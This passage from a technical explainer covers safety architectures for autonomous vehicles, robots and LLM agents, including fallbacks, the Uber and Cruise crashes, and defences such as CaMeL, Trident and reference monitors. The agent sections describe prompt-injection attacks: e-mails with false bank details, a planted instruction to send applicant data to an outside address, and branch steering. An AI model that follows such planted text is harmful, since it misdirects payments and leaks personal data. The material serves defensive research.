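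They also simulated an attack by raising the network's maximum speed command from 1 to 2 m/s. The safe domain reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision. But the attack used an input that the researchers had built in for the purpose, so it tested the speed limits, not whether an intruder could break through the hypervisor. Three of the seven researchers have ties to Accelerat, the company behind the hypervisor.

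The isolation added little delay. More than 99% of messages between the rover's domains made the round trip in 10 microseconds or less. But it complicated the design, because the researchers had to assign every sensor and port to one domain. They used only small neural networks, which did not need an accelerator, so the results give little indication of timing with a large perception network.

The rover also had common causes of failure that the hypervisor could not remove. The network and the monitor used the same three distances, processed from the same laser scanner's data, so neither could detect an obstacle missing from that data. The rover used its camera only to recognise a code at the end of the course. Nesti and colleagues recommend adding a check for sensor faults. Both domains ran versions of Linux, so they could share an operating system fault, and a fault in the hypervisor or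 the chip could stop both.

The warehouse robot can avoid most of these problems because triggering the brakes from its scanner readings takes only a few lines of code. Engineers could run that code on a small separate processor with its own power supply, and fit spring-loaded brakes that close when the power fails.

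## Designing the fallback and the handover to people

Spring-loaded brakes suit the warehouse robot because it can safely stand still almost anywhere. An airliner cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a pile-up. Engineers therefore have to design what the system does after a monitor takes authority away from the learned component, which is called the fallback, and decide whether the fallback can rely on people.

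### Systems that can stop and systems that must keep working

A fail-safe system can shut down when something breaks, because it is safe when off, but a fail-operational system has to keep working. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) applies the term "fail-operational" to cars whose driver is not watching the road. Such a car must operate safely for a certain time after a component fails.

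That time can be short, because the car only has to reach a minimal risk condition. This is a stable state, normally with the car stopped, in which the remaining risk is acceptably low. Until then the car is in degraded operation, with fewer abilities than usual. vbw's *Safety for Automated Driving* (2019), an industry presentation, uses the term "fail degraded" for a system that stays safe during this period.

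Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s brakes gently at 2 m/s². It takes 15 seconds and 225 m to stop, and its backup has to detect the road and steer throughout. If the backup fails once in 100,000 hours on average, the probability that it fails during the stop is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. It is much more likely to have failed earlier without anyone noticing. If the car tests its backup every 10 hours, an average of five hours will have passed since the last test, so the probability that the backup is already broken is 5 × 10⁻⁵, about 1,200 times higher.

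This is a good reason to keep the backup running in "hot standby" instead of starting it only when needed, so that the car can check its output continually. In one such design from the 2019 fault-tree paper, a nominal path with no integrity level (QM) plans normal, comfortable driving, while a safety path at ASIL D plans simpler trajectories using simpler perception. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a similar division for perception alone, with a conventional, deterministic path behind several AI models and a voter.

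Designers have to plan for the fallback early. Kodiak's self-driving trucks switch to a fallback trajectory and stop when they detect a fault, and the company warns that fallbacks are very hard to add later because the software depends so much on the hardware chosen for them.

### Matching the fallback to the situation

The best fallback depends on what has failed and what the system is doing at the time. If an aircraft's learned vision system fails during taxiing, the crew can stop. If it fails just before landing, they may have to climb away and try again with other instruments.

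General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise chose fallbacks according to how much driving ability a car had left. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator lists five degraded states:

| State | Fault | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Harmless | Finish the shift |
| DS2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, with tighter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
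| DS3 | Threatens the ability to drive | Pull over and park |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually on the secondary system and steer clear of intersections |
| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

As the car loses abilities, the manoeuvre gets simpler and the stopping place gets worse. The scale describes the car's own condition, but the right response also depends on its surroundings. A table for the warehouse robot could combine the two:

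| Situation | Fallback |
|---|---|
| The network crashes in an aisle | Brake and wait for a technician |
| The network crashes in a fire door | Stop for people, then creep out along a stored route with the scanner on |
| The scanner fails in a fire door | Stop and sound an alarm, because the robot can no longer detect people reliably |
| The robot may have hit someone | Stay still until a person on site has looked, and let them release the brakes by hand |

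A fallback is also a command that can cause harm, so engineers can apply the four STPA questions to it, including whether the system might issue it in the wrong situation.

### The doer/checker/fallback arrangement

The Autonomous, an industry network started by TTTech Auto, set up a working group in 2021 to compare architectures for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safetronic 2024* (2024), the group compared them on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and the safety of the intended function. The most suitable designs shared a doer/checker/fallback pattern. The doer drives, the checker judges the doer's planned path, and the fallback supplies another path if the checker rejects the first. Making these parts independent enough remained a key challenge.

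In *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) modelled four designs from the group's comparison for unsupervised motorway driving. In the "channel-wise" design, a single checker compares the paths from the doer and the fallback with its own model of the surroundings. Two identical, simple selectors then pass the chosen path to the steering and brakes.

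| What fails | What the car does |
|---|---|
| The doer falls silent or plans an unsafe path, and the checker notices | It follows the fallback's path to a stop |
| The fallback fails, and the checker notices | The doer brings it to a stop |
| The checker falls silent | It carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre |
| The doer plans an unsafe path, and the checker approves it | It follows the unsafe path |
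| One selector fails | It keeps driving, using the other selector |
| Both selectors fail | It carries out the stored manoeuvre |

The stored manoeuvre, such as controlled braking, is for situations in which the car has no path it can trust. In the main version of the model, it fails 15% of the time. The checker fails once in 100,000 hours, and 70% of its failures are silent. Silent checker failures alone therefore lead to an unsafe outcome at a rate of about

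10⁻⁵ × 0.7 × 0.15 ≈ 10⁻⁶ per hour,

the upper limit of the SIL 2 band. A better stored manoeuvre would reduce this rate directly.

The "layer-wise" design has separate checkers for the doer and the fallback. If the fallback or its checker fails, the car keeps driving normally, but a second failure can then be dangerous. In a third design, AD-EYE, the checker sets limits for the doer, but nothing checks the fallback's path.

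The fourth design has three complete driving systems and follows any two that roughly agree. If one stops sending output, the other two continue. If all three disagree, the car uses the stored manoeuvre. The car follows an unsafe path if two systems make the same mistake or if the only one still working is wrong.

Over 35,000 modelled hours, the layer-wise design was the safest overall. The three-system design kept driving longest, as long as its channels rarely disagreed. When Drago and colleagues followed every car until it either stopped safely or reached an unsafe state, AD-EYE stopped safely most often, followed by the channel-wise design. These two designs stop early, while the others keep driving with fewer working parts.

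The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. The model includes no repairs, although a real car would visit a workshop many times in 35,000 hours. It also gives every complex part the same failure rate, because there was no reliable data for setting different ones. The model is more useful for tracing the consequences of each failure than for choosing an architecture.

### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

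A majority vote fails if every system gives a different answer, for example turning left, turning right and going straight. Mobileye therefore uses a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. The primary and the fallback each produce an answer, such as the shape of the lane, and the guardian checks only whether the primary's answer is valid. If it is, the car uses that answer; otherwise, it uses the fallback's.

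The car can tolerate a failure in any one of the primary, the guardian and the fallback. If the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its output and the fallback takes over. If the guardian rejects a good output, the fallback supplies another good one. If the fallback is wrong, it does no harm because the car is still following the primary.

Suppose each system fails with probability ε, independently of the others. The combined system then fails with probability

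ε² + 2ε²(1 − ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³.

The first term covers a wrong answer that the guardian accepts. The second covers a wrong fallback after the guardian has rejected the primary, rightly or wrongly. The result is the same as for a two-out-of-three vote. Slides from Mobileye give the error as order ε² under the same independence assumption, which is the hardest part to justify.

### Waymo's check on planned paths

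Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a robotaxi whose main planner is a learned model. One part of the model combines camera, laser and radar data, and another generates paths for the car. A separate onboard validation layer then verifies each path. To support this check, the model represents objects and the road layout explicitly, as well as in the numerical codes neural networks normally use.

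If the planner chooses a path through a detected cyclist, the layer can reject that path. But the learned model also produces signals for validating paths. If the layer relied on the same list of objects as the planner, both could fail when a cyclist is missing from it. Waymo does not explain how much the layer depends on the model's perception, what happens if the layer itself fails, or what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

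Waymo reports that in well over 100 million driverless miles, its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is strong evidence for the system as a whole, but it does not show how much the validation layer contributes.

*SafetyNet* (2021) reports that, in simulation, adding a comparable fallback layer behind a learned planner reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40% but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a simulated robot arm working near a person. Across 10,000 scenarios, every protective measure improved safety, but the measures sometimes intervened when the AI would have finished the task safely.

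### The Uber crash in Tempe

An attempt to avoid needless interventions contributed to the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A test car running Uber's automated driving system hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
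| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system starts to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel at 39 mph |

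The system reported no faults. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 74 m away, and it could have stopped in about 42 m within Uber's limits on braking.

Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the system was meant to verify the danger or the operator to take over, but the operator received no alert when it began. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Waiting could therefore make an avoidable crash unavoidable, in which case the system would not brake hard.

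When the suppression began, the car was about 22 m from the woman and could no longer stop in time. Braking immediately at Uber's maximum of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. With Uber's additional limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would have been roughly 30 to 35 mph.

Volvo's own collision-avoidance system was also switched off during Uber's tests, and Uber had stopped putting a second operator in the car. After the crash, Uber began keeping the record of an object's movements when its classification changed, allowed maximum braking to make a collision less severe, and brought back the second operator.

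### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi's fallback itself injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver hit the woman and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet.

According to an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, included in Cruise's report, the car was not in a degraded state just before the crash. After a collision, its software selected a stopping manoeuvre based on factors such as the type of object and the point of impact. Pulling over was meant to take the car out of traffic, which is sensible after a minor scrape. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the errors Exponent found. The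 system failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position.

The choice of fallback therefore relied on perception when the collision had made perception less reliable. A safer design would keep the car still after any possible contact with a person, unless it had positive evidence that nobody was underneath or in the way. The car had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian 38 seconds before hitting her. Because people do not vanish, a monitor could have treated her disappearance beside the car as a reason to stay still. Cars that stayed still in such cases would sometimes block traffic after harmless bumps.

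### When a person counts as a safety measure

Exponent also reviewed research on how quickly drivers respond to hazards. Most respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard directly ahead. Attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expect, and drivers at night take about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one.

These figures are for people already driving. Someone who is reading has to look up, understand the scene and reach the controls first, so a takeover will usually take longer. Even in three seconds, a car at 30 m/s travels 90 m. A car that lets its driver look away must therefore keep driving safely until the driver has taken over.

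Uber's operator was supposed to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Instead, she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked away for long periods throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. Uber recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked whether they were following the rules.

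One crash does not show how often supervisors lose attention, but reliable automation gives them little to do. If the warehouse robot's network misses one person in 1,000, its supervisor would see a miss about once every 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The more reliable the network becomes, the longer the supervisor waits between misses.

Engineers can count a person as a safety measure if that person receives a clear signal and has enough time and the means to act. The system must also stay safe if nobody responds, unless tests show that people respond often enough to meet the target. The same conditions apply to a person who approves a software agent's actions.

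A supervisor with a stop button could not replace the robot's scanner. A supervisor who took 1.5 seconds to respond would add 3 m to the robot's normal stopping distance of 1.93 m, which is too far if someone steps out 2 m ahead. But the supervisor could decide whether a stopped robot may restart, since waiting is safe unless the robot is blocking an escape route.

Tests can support only modest claims about how reliably people respond to alarms. By the zero-failure rule, a supervisor would have to respond correctly to about 30 test alarms in a row to show, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most one in ten. The tests would have to be unannounced and take place during normal shifts, because people pay more attention when they expect a test.

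Uber's system handled planned handovers better than emergencies. Before the car left its mapped area, the system gave the operator an early alert to take over. If the operator did not respond, a second alert sounded and the car began to slow.

### Remote assistance

Remote staff have the same problem with time, and they also depend on a data connection. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) notes that remote assistance could not intervene in the Cruise crash before the pull-over ended. The car pulled over without waiting for input from remote operators, although they had useful information. According to interview notes in Cruise's report, one operator saw the pedestrian land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side."

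Remote staff could help more if the car stayed still after a collision until they approved further movement. They would need a view underneath the car or help from someone at the scene, and the car would have to stay stopped if the connection failed.

Staffing is another limit. Suppose each of 100 robotaxis needs help once every 10 hours and each request takes 10 minutes. On average, fewer than two remote assistants would be busy. But if a power cut disabled the traffic lights across the city, all 100 cars might need help at the same time, and most would have to wait wherever their fallback had left them.

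## Applying these structures to systems built on language models

A stopped car or robot usually does no further harm, but stopping a software agent does not recover money it has just paid to the wrong person. Such an agent consists of a language model and tools, which are programs the model can call to send an e-mail, change a file or make a payment. The model reads the user's request, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, until the task is finished.

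Suppose the warehouse uses an agent like this to deal with suppliers. This office agent reads e-mails, looks up orders in a database and pays invoices.

### What changes when the component is a language model

The office agent's tasks are open-ended. If a manager tells it to "deal with the supplier's e-mail", the right actions depend on an e-mail that nobody has read yet, so engineers cannot list those actions in advance.

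The e-mail can also contain hostile instructions, such as a note that the supplier's bank details have changed. Researchers call this prompt injection. It works because the model receives the manager's request and the supplier's text in the same form and may follow either. It also makes failure rates like those used for the robot unreliable for the office agent. The robot's network might fail in only one encounter in 1,000 because hard encounters are rare, but an attacker can send the agent only hard e-mails.

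The robot's recoverable set depended on two numbers, speed and clearance. The office agent's state includes its mailbox, its files, everything it has read so far and other people's bank accounts, and nobody can calculate which states are recoverable. The agent's actions also have no physical limit. The robot can gain only 0.1 m/s between two checks, but a single tool call can empty an account.

A robot driven by a vision-language-action model shares the first two problems. But it still has a mass, a speed and brakes, so more of the earlier structures apply to it.

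| Structure | Robot driven by a foundation model | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex backup | Keeps its guarantee if the robot can stop safely | Can refuse the next call but cannot reverse earlier ones |
| Safety filter | Barrier functions still work on motor commands | There is no "nearest safe" e-mail, so only fixed limits and rules about the order of calls remain |
| Monitor for unusual inputs | Misses many errors, as with other perception networks | An attacker can write text that looks ordinary |
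| Redundant models | Tend to share errors | One hostile text may mislead all of them |

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular applications and ensuring that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. The surrounding software has to enforce this whatever the model outputs.

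### Least privilege and lists of permitted actions

The simplest protection is to give the agent only the tools and access its task requires, a policy called least privilege. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise that an agent should never have more access than its user, and preferably less. They also suggest replacing general tools with narrower ones. The standard "find" command, for example, can run code on the files it finds, so an agent that only needs to look for files should get a tool limited to searching.

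Lists of permitted actions are safer than lists of forbidden ones because designers always forget something. If they forget to permit a harmless action, the agent fails at a task and someone complains, but they may not discover that they forgot to forbid a harmful action until the agent has taken it.

An entry on a permitted list can still be too broad. *Trident* (2026), which presents a defence of the same name, reports 909 simulated attacks on an agent using the model gpt-oss-120b. The only successful attack was an instruction to visit a web page. The designers' policy allowed this without approval in any task in that part of the test. A list of permitted addresses could have blocked the attack.

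Calls that each stay within a limit can also add up to too much. If the office agent may pay at most $5,000 per invoice, it can still pay out $100,000 over 20 invoices. The software therefore has to keep a record of earlier calls and limit their number or the total amount paid.

### Six patterns for separating decisions from untrusted text

Even with few tools, the office agent must be able to make payments, so hostile text could cause it to make improper ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that reduce the influence of such text.

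| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, though a hostile user can still choose any listed action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any untrusted text | Change the content of a planned e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns, for example, yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
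| Dual model | A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text | Falsify the values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The privileged model writes its plan as a program | Alter the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion, such as a database search |

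Each pattern makes the system somewhat less useful. For a programming agent, the safest design considered hides all outside code and documentation from the agent. A quarantined model converts them into a strictly formatted description, for instance with method names of at most 30 characters. Hostile instructions are unlikely to survive the conversion, but the agent also loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

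### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) implements the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose the manager asks the office agent to pay the invoice in a supplier's latest e-mail.

1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the e-mail. It writes a short Python program that fetches the e-mail, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
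2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the amount and the account number, it calls the quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. The interpreter stores both values in variables that the privileged model never sees, and it records where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with a security policy. The policy might require that account numbers come from the company's own supplier records.

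A request in the e-mail for the customer list has no effect, because no line of the program sends that list. But if the e-mail gives a false account number, the program will issue a payment to that account unless the policy in step 4 blocks it. CaMeL therefore needs both the fixed program and the record of where data came from.

Untrusted text can still affect which part of the program runs, which researchers call branch steering. If the program pays an invoice when it is overdue and otherwise waits, a false date in the text can trigger the payment.

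### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

The usual test is AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks involving office work, the messaging service Slack, banking and travel. *Trident* tested CaMeL on it with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no attack succeeded with either model. Without a defence, 34.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

When nobody was attacking, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks from 82.5% to 42.3% with GPT-4.1 and from 86.6% to 46.4% with Sonnet 4.5. The attacks tested on Sonnet 4.5 would have failed without CaMeL, so the 40-point drop brought no measured gain in security. The defence may still be necessary, because attackers can write better injections than those in a published test, and CaMeL's protection does not depend on the model recognising them.

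These figures contradict *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. *AttriGuard* (2026) found CaMeL 10 to 100 times slower than undefended agents, which took 11 to 14 seconds per task.

CaMeL's main weakness is that it plans before it reads the untrusted text. In Trident's second test, ReplanInject, 43 of the 45 tasks leave part of the plan to that text. CaMeL completed the task in only 116 of 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data, and in another 377 the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

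### When one agent gives instructions to another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the combined system can be insecure even if CaMeL protects each agent.

Researchers asked a group of three agents to send a colleague, Julie, a Slack message summarizing some job applications. One agent searched the database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. They had planted an instruction in the database to e-mail the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data and followed their original programs. The coordinator then included the planted instruction with the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so its program sent the applicants' details to both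 Julie and the outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues added the missing barrier between agents in a version of CaMeL called multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data through separate channels. Its interpreter blocks any instruction that contains the output of a tool. They tested it with five models and 949 attacked tasks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL.

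Their results also suggest that the performance loss from these protections is shrinking. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two models. Stronger models are probably better at writing a program that anticipates what the data will contain.

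When an agent could not find data for the requested dates, it still sometimes returned data for other dates, and the coordinator's fixed program continued without detecting the mismatch. The interpreter can also label a value as trusted when the value depends on an untrusted condition, so the implementation does not yet fully meet the assumptions of the security argument.

### Letting the plan change within limits

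Trident is meant to recover the lost tasks by letting the agent revise its plan after reading an e-mail. It uses three language models. A planner chooses the tool calls without reading any untrusted text, which goes to a data model that cannot call tools. A policy model writes the rules for each task using only trusted inputs: the user's request, the administrator's general policy and the tool descriptions. A conventional program called the reference monitor checks the outputs of all three models.

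The planner gets information about an e-mail only through queries with a fixed set of answers. In the office agent, one query might check whether the e-mail contains an invoice, which has two possible answers and reveals log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Another might identify which of three registered suppliers sent it, which reveals log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The planner cannot read free text, such as the amount, but can pass it to the payment tool, which has an upper limit. The account number comes from the supplier records.

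The monitor adds up the bits and stops answering when the total reaches a budget β. A second budget, σ, covers the information the planner gets from whether calls succeed or fail. With the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's decisions held fixed, hostile text can select among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of observable actions. A computer-checked proof establishes this bound, and selected parts of the program that runs have also been verified.

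The bound is loose in practice. A typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for success or failure. Even 24 bits allow almost 17 million sequences. In the main tests, the budgets were too high to take effect, so the protection came from the policies, the user's approval and sealing the text.

The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 under attack. For Trident, it assumes a user who approves every request.

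| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject tasks completed | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Trident | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

If the user instead rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, no ReplanInject attack succeeded with any of the four models. Real users would fall in between. Trident asked for approval about once per attacked task on ReplanInject, and only 6% to 9% of those requests involved the attack. A user who has approved a dozen harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it, much like the robot's supervisor waiting for a rare miss.

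Trident did worst on tasks where the e-mail determined which actions to take. It completed only 22% to 41% of them. Most of the successful attacks also occurred in these tasks, because the attacker's request looked like one more item on the supplier's list. Trident also cost $0.10 to $0.24 per ReplanInject run, compared with at most about $0.05 without a defence.

Progent, another defence, has a language model update its rules after reading the results of tool calls. Hostile text in those results can therefore loosen the rules meant to contain it. When users approved every update, 7% to 42% of ReplanInject attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

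### Enforcing rules outside the model

Trident's monitor is what security engineers call a reference monitor. *VIGIL* (2026) defines this as a trusted component that nothing can bypass and that stops any action that breaks a policy.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing such policies. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the office agent, the trigger could be a payment, the condition could be that the recipient is not in the supplier records, and the response could be to ask the manager. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or tell the model to reconsider. The last response is the weakest because it returns the decision to the unverified component.

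They tested their rules on three kinds of agent. The rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs written by a coding agent and prevented traffic violations in all eight driving scenarios. Without the rules, a household robot carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard, but with them it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules took milliseconds.

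These results show the rules work for hazards their designers know about. Wang and colleagues wrote the coding rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. When they had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules, these caught 87% of risky programs in new cases and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

Some policies concern a sequence of calls. *Soteria* (2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent must compute a refund from an existing reservation. Its monitor blocks calls that break such a rule and directs the agent back to a plan the software has already verified. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested rules over whole sequences on recorded runs and found that their value depends as much on what the recordings contain as on the rules. If a log omits where a refund amount came from, no rule can check that source. Broad rules also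 cause false alarms. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), 29.3% of harmless runs triggered the generic rules.

A monitor's position also affects what it can detect. If it checks only the tool call, it may detect that the agent ran a script but not what the script did. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore enforces rules in the operating system.

Blocking calls does not always reduce performance, but a check helps only if the agent makes the mistakes it covers. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that checks before each action increased the number of completed tasks, because they prevented mistakes that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish. The checks in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) had no significant effect.

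### Using a second language model as the checker

Rules like these cannot determine whether an e-mail is misleading or a payment is what the manager intended. Many designers therefore use a second language model, which can at least attempt these judgments, to approve or block each action.

*CAITLYN* (2026) found that the protection from using a language model as a judge varied greatly between tests. At most 0.4% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but 18% to 24% succeeded on SafeClawBench, so relying on the AgentDojo result alone would greatly overestimate the protection. On a third test, the judge also raised false alarms in up to 9.7% of harmless runs.

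An attacker can also keep trying. If each hostile e-mail has a one in five chance of getting past the judge, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%.

A rule that permits payments only to registered accounts blocks a payment to any other account on the twentieth attempt just as it does on the first. Engineers can verify the few lines of code that enforce the rule and state exactly what it prevents. They cannot do this for a language-model judge, which may also make the same errors as the agent, especially if both use the same model.

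But the rule would not catch a false invoice from a registered supplier, whereas a judge might. Designers can use both if the judge can block actions that the rules permit but cannot permit actions that the rules block. A mistaken or deceived judge then cannot allow more than the rules do, although it may stop harmless work.

### Robots driven by foundation models

Checks on text are not enough for a robot. Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction without harmful words can still cause a dangerous movement, and text checks do not test whether a movement is physically safe. A filter on the motor commands can test this, even if hostile text has misled the model.

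*Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robots that follow directions in everyday language through buildings. The model may only propose turns of up to 45 degrees and forward steps of up to 75 cm. A conventional planner simulates many candidate paths to the proposed spot and accepts one only if each step keeps at least a fraction γ of the robot's previous clearance from obstacles. With γ = 0.9, a robot 1 m from a wall must end its next step at least 0.9 m away. If no path passes, the robot stands still.

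The method comes with a proof that the robot never hits anything if the map is correct and the robot moves exactly as commanded. Kulkarni and colleagues ran the system on a humanoid and a four-legged robot. But a walking robot cannot stop instantly in mid-stride, and standing still does not keep it clear of a person walking towards it.

Results for robot arms have improved since the AEGIS filter, which protected only the gripper. The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and any object it is holding. On SafeLIBERO, a simulated test with obstacles near the objects the arm has to move, it increased the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. The arm also completed more tasks than without the filter. The safety guarantee assumes that the cameras never underestimate an obstacle's size, and nearly 9% of runs still involved a collision.

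*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) tested a mobile robot in the real world. The robot completed 61.1% of its tasks both with and without a shield, but it collided in 27.8% of runs without the shield and in none of the 18 runs with it. With so few runs, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. In one run, the external tracking system reported the wrong position and the robot lost its way, but it still avoided obstacles because the shield used only the robot's own laser scanner.

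These filters prevent collisions, but a household robot can do damage in other ways. If someone tells a robot to pour a mug of water onto a laptop, the arm can do so without touching anything it should avoid. Wang and colleagues prevent this with a rule that permits pouring only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. The rule depends on accurate recognition, so it will still permit pouring onto a laptop that the perception network labels as a houseplant. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception components report their uncertainty and output "unknown" when the evidence is poor. The rule could then block the pour, but only if the network reports high uncertainty when it mislabels the laptop.

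## Arguing that the system is safe and keeping the argument valid after changes

The warehouse robot's engineers now have a hazard analysis, test results, a braking calculation and a plan for failures. They still have to show that together these are enough to conclude that the robot is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, defines it in similar terms, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces the definition to the British defence standard Def Stan 00-56.

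### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the scanner fails in at most one encounter in 10,000". Evidence is a test report, proof or other record that establishes facts about a claim. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. An assumption is a claim accepted without support, such as "the floor is dry".

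Engineers usually draw the safety argument as a tree with the main claim at the top. Two notations are common. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is named after its three main elements. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a claim is called a goal, the method of dividing it is called a strategy, and the evidence is called a solution. GSN also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications.

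Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the safety consultancy Adelard, build safety arguments from five kinds of step, which came from a study of real safety cases. A step can divide a claim into parts, make a vague claim precise, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, calculate or prove a result, or connect a claim to evidence. Each step may need a side claim that explains why the step is valid.

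### A small safety case for the robot

The top claim is that the robot is safe enough to work among trained staff. This is too vague to test, so the first step restates it as a claim that the robot seriously injures someone at most once in 10 million hours. At 10 encounters an hour, this corresponds to the robot's limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million encounters. The next step calculates that figure from three smaller claims.

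| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A. The network misses a person in at most 1 encounter in 1,000 | 3,700 independent encounters without a miss | The test encounters resemble those in the warehouse |
| B. The scanner and its brake controller fail in at most 1 encounter in 10,000 | 37,000 encounters without a failure while the network is switched off, plus a code review | The floor is dry and the robot drives at 2 m/s or less |
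| C. The two channels fail independently | Separate sensors, processors and power supplies, and tests in situations that might be hard for both | The engineers have found every important shared cause |

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends that every step in the argument be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Claims A and B alone do not meet this standard, because two channels with low failure rates may still fail together. Adding claim C makes the step deductive.

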